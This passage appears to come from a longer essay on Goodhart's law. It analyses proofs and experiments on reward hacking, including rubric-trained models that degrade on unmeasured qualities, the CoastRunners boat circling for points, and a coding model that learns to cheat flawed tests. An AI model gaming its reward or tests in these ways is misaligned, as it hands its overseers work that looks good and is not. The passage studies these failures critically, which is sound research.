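A proof that a strong optimizer will game an imperfect score, and not only that it could, has to include a reason for the optimizer to give up what the score leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use scarcity as that reason. In one of their examples, the designers of a system that ranks posts care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total of the amounts is 20, with each at 5. If the score is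 the sum of revenue and engagement alone, a perfect optimizer raises both to about 7.07 and lets diversity and well-being fall as low as they can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed and incomplete score eventually makes the outcome worse for the designer than any level chosen in advance. The optimizer has to push the score to its highest attainable value, or upwards without end if the score has no limit. Any extreme change to the world has to be impossible or bad. And at least one attribute missing from the score must be able to fall far enough. If diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the ranking system ends with a total of about 14.1, which is a loss if the total started at 16 and a gain if it started at 10. The result also doesn't apply if the system keeps the missing attributes constant, or if the designer can revise the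 score along the way. Somebody therefore has to check whether a particular optimizer and its surroundings meet these conditions.

### Wang and Huang's proof

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, aim for premises that need no such checking. They write that no researcher working on AI alignment should find any of their axioms "deniable". Four of the axioms are that quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and tone; that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has; that the agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation, which they call effective optimization; and that the agent's effort is finite. They add a fifth axiom, about tools, later. They argue that anyone who denies effective optimization denies that training can align an AI at all.

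The proof also needs a model of the agent. In this model, more effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns, and the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Let w be the value that the designer places on a dimension and r the reward that the evaluation gives for it. The agent's weights are then

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured dimension, and
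- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how closely the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation. Near 0, the agent does what the designer wants whether or not anyone measures it, while near 1 it acts only to raise its score.

Wang and Huang define a dimension's *distortion index* as the agent's weight on it divided by the designer's. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ + λr/w, which is always larger, for a measured one. If both allocations give every dimension some effort, the agent must put less into each unmeasured dimension than the designer would. If it put at least as much into one of them, the higher indices of the measured dimensions would require it to put more than the designer's amount into each of those, and at least the designer's amount into every other unmeasured dimension. The total would then exceed the budget.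 Only one allocation is best for the designer, so the agent's must be worse for the designer.

Economists will recognize the conclusion. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang describe their contribution as applying this idea to AI, where researchers can often inspect the evaluation and calculate r instead of guessing it.

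A small example shows how much the theorem delivers. There is one measured and one unmeasured dimension, quality is the square root of effort, the budget is 1, both dimensions are worth 1 to the designer, the evaluation rewards the measured one at 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If it puts effort a into the measured dimension and b into the unmeasured one, it maximizes √a + 0.5√b. At the best point for the agent, a little more effort brings the same gain in either place:

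1/(2√a) = 0.5/(2√b), so √a = 2√b and a = 4b.

The agent therefore splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2. The true value is √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.342. An even split would give 1.414, so the designer loses about 5 percent. The table shows results for different values of λ and the budget.

| λ | Budget | Effort, measured | Effort, unmeasured | True value | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
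| 0.1 | 1 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 1.412 | 1.414 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.342 | 1.414 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.683 | 2.828 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.095 | 1.414 | 22.6% |

### What the theorem rules out

An agent in this example that split its effort evenly would not count as a counterexample, even though the theorem seems to rule out an even split. The theorem covers only agents with λ above 0, and an agent with λ = 0 would choose an even split. Nobody can look up an agent's λ beforehand. Wang and Huang describe it as a behavioural parameter, which researchers estimate by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation. An agent that doesn't shift its effort under evaluation gets an estimate of 0, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

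The problem is that the axiom of effective optimization already contains most of the conclusion. If effort is finite and the evaluation rewards only some dimensions, an agent that responds to the evaluation moves effort towards those dimensions and away from the rest. The proof adds that this shift can't accidentally benefit the designer, but only because the starting point is the best possible allocation, which nothing can improve on.

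The same comparison shows that the result is much weaker than the word "hacking" suggests, because any shortfall counts, however small. With λ at 0.1, the agent still puts 45 percent of its effort into a dimension that nobody measures, and the designer loses about a seventh of one percent. By this standard, a good teacher who spends slightly too long on exam technique is also hacking. The result is inevitable almost by definition, because an agent that gives any weight to an incomplete evaluation departs from the ideal, and Wang and Huang count every departure as hacking.

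The theorem also doesn't imply that stronger agents do worse. Wang and Huang use the budget to represent an agent's capability. In the example, quadrupling the budget doubles the true value and leaves the percentage loss unchanged. This neither supports the trend version of the claim nor resembles the burning boat. The loss does grow with λ, but λ is defined as how strongly the evaluation influences behaviour, so calling it "strength" would make the trend true by definition. Deriving a large loss requires further assumptions, for instance about how often the score is badly wrong.

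Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some critical capability an agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that evaluators find harder to assess. They say that they haven't proved this, that it rests on an assumption people could reasonably deny, and that testing it would require sufficiently capable systems. They describe what determines the critical level but don't give it a value. The conjecture is a threshold claim with the same problems as the example of metals and their melting points, and the theorem doesn't make it any more certain.

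### The conditions for failure

Wang and Huang can reply to the charge that their claim is empty, because they specify that their framework does not apply if quality has only one dimension, if the evaluation covers every dimension, or if the agent doesn't respond to evaluation. They think one-dimensional quality is unrealistic for complex tasks, but that full coverage may be possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program is correct.

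These conditions resemble two of the rescues in the Breakout case, that the objective was good enough and that the optimizer was too weak. Stating them in advance is better than discovering them after an awkward result. But Wang and Huang accept that the number of quality dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality. If an agent neglects nothing on a list of ten dimensions, the analyst can add an eleventh, and the evaluation is incomplete again.

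They also count any single score as a one-dimensional evaluation, however much information goes into it. In the example, the sum of the two qualities would then be an incomplete evaluation, yet an agent that maximizes this sum splits its effort evenly, as the designer wants. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* made this point about single scores, which shows that the axioms alone don't force any distortion. The proof relies on the model's more specific assumption that the evaluation rewards some dimensions and ignores the others entirely.

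### The predictions

Wang and Huang call their proven results falsifiable and propose to test them by comparing an agent's actual distortion with the index. They state that an agent puts more effort into dimensions with a higher index, too much into measured dimensions with an index above 1, and too little into those with an index below 1.

Parts of this don't follow from the paper's own model. If the reward for the measured dimension in the example drops from 1 to 0.9, its index falls to 0.95. By the paper's account the agent should then neglect that dimension, but in the model the agent gives it 78 percent of the effort, when the designer would give it half. Whether the agent neglects a dimension depends on how its index compares with that of the other dimension, which is still 0.5 here. The ranking can fail too. If the unmeasured dimension is worth 4 to the designer and the measured one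 is worth 1, the unmeasured dimension has the lower index and still gets 80 percent of the effort.

An experiment could still contradict a narrower prediction. Among dimensions that the designer values equally and that are equally hard to improve, the agent should put more effort where the index is higher. The test would be stricter if the same λ had to fit several runs, for the reason Simon gave about y = kx. With square-root returns, an agent that splits its effort 80 to 20 on a budget of 1 must do the same on a budget of 4. If it moves to 90 to 10, no single λ fits both runs.

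The other prediction concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Under the fifth axiom, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does at least some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools, because an agent can combine two tools well or badly. If every pair counts, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. They predict that the same model will show worse quality on unevaluated dimensions when it has more tools.

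The calculation about coverage is sound, but it doesn't prove that lower coverage means a greater loss. If the example is extended to many dimensions, each worth 1, and the evaluation measures half of them, the loss is again 5.1 percent. If it measures one in a hundred, the loss is only 0.5 percent, because there are so few measured dimensions for effort to shift to. With λ at 0.5, the loss never exceeds 5.7 percent at any level of coverage. An experiment in which extra tools did no harm would therefore refute the prediction but not the theorem.

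### Evidence on the predictions

Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave them for future work, including experiments that vary the number of tools. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, uses finite-evaluation accounts to explain why agents neglect dimensions that an evaluation omits, but this explanation isn't a test of whether they do.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for inspecting reward models, the learned scoring functions that stand in for human preferences during training. The library includes a version of the distortion index. The paper also describes an experiment well suited to testing the index, but lists it as not yet run. Researchers would build a reward model while deliberately leaving one dimension of quality out of the evaluation, calculate the index, train an agent against the reward model, and check whether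 the dimension identified by the index is the one that gets worse.

The closest results come from training with rubrics. A language model judges an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way on medical questions with an accurate judge. About 90 percent of the weight in their rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to errors and other things it should avoid. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of questions, but judges from the same group of AI models, working without the rubric, preferred the original model's on 78 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by about 1 point, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness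 by 2.9.

The direction of the change fits the theory, since the agent improved on what the rubric rewarded and got worse on other things. The fit is loose, however, because the theorem compares an agent with the best possible allocation of a fixed amount of effort, while Mahmoud and colleagues compared a trained model with its earlier self, which wrote shorter answers. Conciseness may also have fallen for a different reason. In Wang and Huang's model, performance on one dimension falls only because effort goes elsewhere, but adding facts to an answer directly makes it longer.

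*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine but not in writing. In medicine, training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In writing, two AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time, although a writing rubric surely leaves something out too. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained model may still write worse than the best possible writer. But that means no comparison with the untrained model can refute the theorem, and nobody has a best possible writer to compare with.

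The evidence is better on how rewards affect dimensions that a rubric does cover. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria of a chat rubric into five dimensions and tracked each one during training. Heavily weighted dimensions improved, lightly weighted ones stagnated or declined, and conciseness scores fell steadily. The researchers then changed the training so that each dimension counted equally. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, but performance on a separate chat benchmark late in training was 5 points higher. In medicine, where the original weights were more even, the gain was about 2 points. These results are roughly what one would expect from the index. But Xia and colleagues weren't testing the index and didn't calculate it, and one can infer little about distortion from a rubric's weights without knowing how much users value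 each dimension.

The effect of a reward also depends on how its criteria are combined, not only on their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of every medical criterion but gave credit only if all the criteria in a group were met, which recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Wang and Huang can accommodate such rewards by replacing each fixed weight with the rate at which the reward changes as quality improves. However, they evaluate that rate at the behaviour the agent settles on, which researchers don't know until they have trained the agent.

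One measurement in the same study comes closer to a forecast. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. One would expect such incentives behind long answers that bury the decision. But the researchers had chosen edits that mirrored what trained models do, so they already knew which behaviour to look for. If someone chose the edits first, published the expected ranking and only then trained the model, the ranking could turn out to be wrong.

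## The view that the claim holds only under conditions that can be stated in advance

Every proof that a strong optimizer will game an imperfect score depends on a premise that somebody has to check, such as scarcity. The third view makes these premises part of the claim. On this view, "strong optimizers always game imperfect objectives" is false, and they do so if and only if the gap between score and goal has some stated property. A strong optimizer would refute this claim by gaming an objective that lacks the property or by not gaming one that has it. If no gaming occurs, defenders of the claim can call the objective "good enough" only if it lacked the property before anyone ran the optimizer.

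The property that researchers have studied most is how often the gap takes extreme values.

### Two scores with the same correlation

In the earlier example of a noisy measurement, the score was the goal plus an independent error, and both the goal and the error followed the same bell curve. If that curve is *standard normal*, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the goal is on average half the score. Stricter selection on the score therefore keeps raising the average goal, no matter how strict it gets.

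Now suppose the error instead has probability density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Its average is still 0 and its standard deviation is still 1, so the new score has the same correlation with the goal as the old one, about 0.71. The two errors differ in their *tails*, the parts of a distribution far from the average. As x grows, the chance that the error exceeds x falls faster than exponentially for the normal error, but only roughly as 1/x³ for the new one. An error is *heavy-tailed* if this chance eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

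| Score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the average goal value rises to about 1.5 as the score increases, then falls back towards 0, the average over all candidates. Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed error is the less harmful of the two. Only about one candidate in 60 scores higher than that, so a team that compared the two scores on a few dozen random candidates would probably prefer the one with the heavy-tailed error, even though it fails at higher scores.

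*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains the difference by comparing the probabilities of different ways to reach a high score. Fewer than 1 percent of normal errors above 4 are also above 5. An extreme value of either the goal or the error is therefore very improbable, and the most likely way to score 10 is to get about 5 from each. With heavy-tailed errors, 53 percent of those above 4 are also above 5. The most likely way to score 10 is then, by far, a single huge error, which leaves the goal close to where it would have been anyway.

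Both scores are imperfect, but the goal keeps benefiting from selection on the score with the normal error, however strong that selection is. If gaming requires that the goal stop benefiting, this score is a counterexample, at least in theory, to both the universal and threshold versions of the claim.

### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang worked through several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat optimization as selecting the top 10 percent of scorers, then the top 1 percent, and so on, and examine the correlation between score and goal among those selected. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to zero and *strong* if it turns negative.

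A negative correlation can arise, even though the score contains the goal, if the error follows a power law, meaning that its chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. When such an error passes a high value, it overshoots on average by an amount proportional to that value. To reach a cutoff of 10, a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, while one with a goal of 1 needs at least 9. The worse candidate therefore overshoots by more on average and has the higher expected score among candidates that reach the cutoff.

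In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Antoine Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes mainly by the average goal instead. They call an outcome *strong* if the goal falls to its lowest possible value, *weak* if it stays below some level short of its maximum, and *benign* if it rises to its maximum even though the score stops giving information about it. Two normal distributions produce the benign outcome, because the survivors all have high goals but their scores become so similar that the differences between them reveal little.

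| What happens to the average goal as selection tightens | Example | Name in the 2024 paper | Name in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises without limit. | Normal goal, normal error | Weak | Benign |
| It levels off below its maximum. | Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error | Weak | Weak |
| It rises, then returns to its average before selection. | Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error | Strong | Weak |
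| It falls to its lowest value. | Large errors accompany bad goals | Strong, or "infinite" if there is no lowest value | Strong |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses another term, "catastrophic", for a goal that ends up no better than before selection. A prediction of "strong Goodhart" therefore can't be tested until someone says which definition it uses. An experiment in which quality rises and then returns to its starting level would confirm the prediction under the 2024 definition and refute it under the 2025 one.

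Two further cases from the 2024 paper matter for the threshold and trend versions. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, the correlation among survivors approaches 1, so an imperfect score becomes more reliable as optimization pressure increases. In computer calculations with a log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed but less so than a power law, the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that these calculations may be unreliable. If the calculations are right, a clear decline in the goal doesn't prove that stronger optimization will keep making things worse.

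### When the error depends on the goal

All of these cases except the one in the table's last row assume that the error is independent of the goal. Under that assumption, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, selecting for a high score never gives a lower average value of the goal than choosing at random. If selection does worse than random choice on the goal, something in the model is wrong, most likely the independence assumption.

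A review beneath the post calls independence implausible. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and it may work quite differently elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where an optimizer has made far more lifelike dummies than there are humans. The error in that world is large because of the optimizer's actions, so it is nothing like random noise.

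Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error follow normal distributions with variances a and b and covariance c, which measures how far they move together. Among candidates above a high cutoff m, the goal averages approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With variances of 1 and no covariance, this is m/2 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive, but it is positive whenever the score and the goal are positively correlated to begin with. So if the goal and the error are jointly normal, a score that starts out useful stays useful however strong the optimization, whether or not its errors depend on the goal.

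The result is very different in their second case, where the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to come with low goal values. If the error's density falls as 1/x³ from a minimum of 1, candidates that score above 10 have an average goal value of about 0.01. If it falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.001. The lighter tail does more damage here, whereas a heavier tail does more when errors are independent of the goal, so the condition can't depend on the tail's thickness alone.

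A light-tailed error can also stop the goal from rising. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 if the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of the goal. Very high scores are most likely to come from a large error combined with a goal between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues put the average goal in the limit at 0. It should be 1, because selection favours the top of that range, but in either case the goal stops rising.

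Nor does failure require an unlimited score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a language model that can give three answers to a question:

| Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality are positively correlated across the model's normal output because the worst answer is rare. A perfect optimizer gives that answer every time, so average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

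A condition that covers such cases has to specify which behaviours the score gets wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes errors by their effect on training. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, maximizing the score can lead to reward hacking. If the bad output scores below the best one but above the model's current average, maximizing the score doesn't favour settling on it, but training may stall near it for a while. Quality lags in both cases, so an observer who sees a plateau can't yet conclude that the model is gaming its score.

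### Reward models and the KL penalty

Researchers have already partly tested the conditional view on the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. When developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

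Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that an output from the original model scores above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, which makes the average score 1.5. A new model could produce outputs that score above 100 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a million. Its average score would double to about 3, with a KL divergence of 0.08. It could instead produce outputs that score above 10,000 one time in ten thousand, instead of one time in a trillion. The average would again be about 3, but the divergence would be only 0.002. The average score can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the high scores come from errors, performance on the actual goal hardly changes, because the new model almost always behaves like the old one.

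By contrast, if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy for the penalized score can reach any level of the goal if developers relax the penalty enough. But the first result shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them and that the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together.

They then examined two open-source reward models, one built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (words and word fragments), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on generated text looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

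Random sampling rarely reaches extreme rewards, so they also used a search algorithm to look for token strings with unusually high rewards. An optimizer that used the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would raise its average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, though they expect a light-tailed reward to mean a light-tailed error. Their measurements are also incomplete, because no search could cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings. A reward model that accepts texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A test therefore needs a looser definition, and Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed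 curve fits it well.

If the error has light tails and is independent of the goal, harder optimization shouldn't hurt, but Leo Gao and his co-authors had already found that it does with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error and the goal weren't independent. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open-source models, or that the models in Gao's experiments might have had heavy tails that the open-source ones lack.

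Any of these explanations could be right, but they all explain a result that was already known. A defender of the claim who can choose among them afterwards can avoid refutation as easily as one who can always call an optimizer too weak. To test the conditional claim, researchers would have to measure both the tails and the dependence in one reward model, predict whether quality will fall, and only then optimize against that model.

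### A randomly built nail factory

The claim may also depend on where the optimizer starts. In *Constructing Goodhart*, the researcher John Wentworth looks for the simplest system in which optimizing a good proxy does worse than not optimizing at all, and finds one surprisingly hard to build. Adding random noise of roughly constant size to the goal isn't enough.

He then considers the old story in which managers judged Soviet nail factories by how many nails they made, and the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying more machines affects only the number, so counting nails is a good way to decide how many machines to buy. But a smaller mould makes more nails and also makes them smaller, so the count is a bad guide to the shape of the mould.

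If someone set up the factory at random, however, aiming for more nails would probably do no harm at first. A random mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it is too big, shrinking it produces more nails of a more useful size. In general, a change that raises the proxy in a random system is as likely to help the other things that matter as to hurt them.

Real factories usually start at a *Pareto optimum* rather than in a random state. People have already made all the improvements that had no downside, so nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. Making more nails now means making them smaller or weaker. Even this may help for a while if perfectionist managers had been making too few nails, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

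An example from the comments on the essay shows this exactly. The goal is to maximize the sum of two numbers, x and y, where x² + y² can't exceed 2, but the score counts only x. The sum starts at 1, with x = 0 and y = 1. Raising x to 1 brings the sum to 2, its maximum. Raising x further forces y down, and at the highest possible score x is about 1.41, y is 0 and the sum is about 1.41.

The breaking point in this example is x = 1, and anyone who knows the constraint can calculate it before the search begins. The example also suggests that, with the same flawed score, harm should appear sooner in a real system that people have already tuned well than in one built at random. An experiment could contradict this prediction without anyone estimating a tail.

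### Locating the breaking point beforehand

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that the outcome depends on conditions but deny that anyone can check them for general-purpose AI. In their view, what developers want from such a system is too vague and context-dependent to write as a formula. Without that formula, nobody can calculate the error, so nobody can know its tail. They conclude that the point at which optimization starts to do harm "cannot be located ex ante". They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and argue for a limit on how far developers optimize these systems.

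Their case for the default is weaker than their case for ignorance. They argue that the error probably has a thicker tail than the goal, because a score leaves many things unconstrained. They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, yet they assume that relative thickness mainly decides the outcome. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, which Maier and colleagues cite, a lighter error tail does more damage. If nobody can know how thick the tails are, it is also hard to see how anyone can know which outcome is the default.

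The point at which stronger selection becomes harmful is hard to find, even with a formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule based on the correlation between score and goal. If the correlation is 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent may be harmful, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their own cases, where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule would put the limit at about one candidate in 256, while the harm began only at around one in four million.

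El-Mhamdi and Hoang also propose a warning sign that needs no formula: the algorithm changes the environment it acts on. In a simulation, they recommended content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the score underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available version achieved 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

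Maier and colleagues also conclude too quickly that the error can't be measured if nobody can write down the goal. People who can't define a good answer can often still rate one, and the difference between the rating and the score is an estimate of the error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this to *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses ratings paired with scores to look for the breaking point, the value of n at which average true quality peaks.

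In the model with three possible answers, anyone who knows each answer's probability, quality and score can calculate, without running the optimizer, how average quality will change. Average quality is 0.74 for a single answer, rises to 0.84 for the best of 4, falls below 0.74 at the best of 19 and reaches 0.47 at the best of 100.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. This can't be right in general. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their scores fall in the top 1 percent or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then rises from 0.41 for one answer to 0.63 for the best of 3, falls to 0.29 for the best of 25, and rises again to 0.99 for the best of 500. A team that stopped at 3 because quality fell after that would miss the higher quality at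 500.

A more serious problem is that ratings reveal little about behaviour missing from the sample. If a team rates 50 random outputs from the model with three answers, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them is the worst answer. The team would then expect quality to approach 0.9 as n grows, when it actually approaches 0.4. If an exploit appears once in a million outputs, a team that rates a thousand will miss it 99.9 percent of the time, while an optimizer that searches a million has a 63 percent chance of finding it. In general, predicting from ratings alone what a search through a million outputs will find requires something like a million ratings.

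Statisticians who study floods and market crashes handle this problem by extrapolating. They fit a curve to the largest values in a sample and extend it to larger ones. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses a similar method to describe the upper tail of a reward model's scores separately for each prompt. But two scores with the same tail can contain very different errors. Extrapolation also assumes that extreme values continue the pattern of ordinary ones. That may hold for a rater's random mistakes, but circling the lagoon in CoastRunners wasn't a more extreme version of ordinary racing, so a curve fitted to the scores of ordinary races would not have predicted it.

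Researchers can also search for the extremes deliberately, as Kwa and colleagues did with their token strings. This reaches much more extreme cases than random sampling, but the search is itself an optimizer. If it finds an exploit, a comparable or stronger optimizer presumably could too. Finding none, however, is only weak evidence that optimizers searching harder or differently would also fail.

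Some conditions don't involve extremes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires only that score and goal be correlated across the behaviour of some starting policy, which a team can estimate from ratings. It proves a lower limit on how much the true reward improves if the optimizer maximizes the score minus a penalty for departing from that behaviour. Unlike KL divergence, the penalty is based on how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. The guarantee states in advance a condition that a team can check and a minimum improvement that the team can then test for, though it doesn't show where an optimizer without the penalty would start to do harm.

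Maier and colleagues are probably right that nobody can yet predict when selection will start to do harm in large AI systems, since the most important exploits may be too rare to sample and too strange to extrapolate. Their objection doesn't apply to systems small enough to examine completely. In a game with a few thousand possible behaviours and a written goal, a researcher can calculate each behaviour's score and how well it meets the goal, use the results to predict when the harm will start, and then run the optimizer to test the prediction.

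## Can strength be measured without looking at whether the optimizer games?

Suppose two agents train on the CoastRunners score and only one ends up circling in the lagoon. Calling that agent the stronger optimizer because it circles would make the claim that strong optimizers always game true by definition. A test needs a measure of strength that a researcher can apply without knowing whether either agent circled.

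### Samples, steps and distance

The most direct approach is to measure how much the optimizer searches. In best-of-n selection, the number of answers, n, is a natural measure of strength. The researcher picks n before the model writes anything, so n can't depend on whether the winning answer exploits a flaw. The number of training steps has the same advantage.

Counts like these work well for one optimizer on one task, but they don't carry over to other optimizers or tasks. If one model produces an exploit in 1 of every 50 answers and a second model does so in 1 of every 5,000, then 100 answers from the first model have an 87 percent chance of including an exploit, compared with 2 percent for the second.

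The effect of a training step also depends on what the model has already learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing a flawed set of tests. After about 164 steps, it was cheating in a quarter of its programs. Later they rewarded a copy of the model for passing a complete set of tests instead, which cut cheating to 3 percent. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and the model took 22 steps to return to cheating in a quarter of its programs.

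KL divergence from the original model could provide a common scale for strength. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Researchers can also estimate it for a model trained by reinforcement learning without knowing the true objective. But a model can diverge a long way without any search. Suppose a chatbot opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and someone makes it always say "Sure". Its KL divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69, which is higher than the 0.64 for picking the best of four answers, even though the new opening may not improve the score at all.

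In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning to the same kind of scores. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar effect, and concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

They also considered measuring strength by the proxy score itself, which made the two methods look more alike. That measure brings back the problem of the two boats, since an exploit is one of the best ways to get a high score. Nobody can tell which agents are strong, either, until they know how high the score can go. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that many researchers had studied before an improved search in 2021 found that it could cartwheel. Earlier agents would have counted as strong until the cartwheel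 beat them by so much that it broke the simulator.

### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a way to count the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the optimizer's preferences. The measure is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of optimization power.

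Suppose the CoastRunners boat could steer 1,024 courses, all equally likely if it steers at random. If circling in the lagoon scores the most points, random steering would do that well one time in 1,024, so a boat that circles shows 10 bits of optimization. A boat that races well, on a course that ranks 64th on points, shows only 4 bits, because random steering would do at least as well one time in 16.

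Those figures come from ranking the courses by points. If half of all courses are at least as good for the race as circling in the lagoon, the circling boat achieves just 1 bit on the true objective. Yudkowsky's measure uses the optimizer's own preferences, so the obvious ranking for an agent that trains on the score is by score. But suppose the four highest-scoring courses all circle in the lagoon. Any boat with at least 8 bits must be steering one of those four. The claim that every boat with at least 8 bits games its score is then true in this game, but it follows from counting courses, and no boat's behavior could refute it.

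The number of bits also depends on what would have happened without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, represents this by a default distribution over outcomes. Circling counts as 10 bits if the default is random steering, but about 20 if the default is an experienced racer who would circle in only one run in a million.

Researchers can make the measure independent of gaming by applying it to a different score. They could train the same learning algorithm, with the same budget, on a score for progress around the course, and count its bits there. If it achieves 8 bits, they can call it strong before it trains on the flawed score. This assumes that an algorithm that learns well from one score will learn about as well from the other. That may not be true, because targets that reappear every few seconds give much more frequent feedback than laps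 do.

### Scores on other tasks and on the same task

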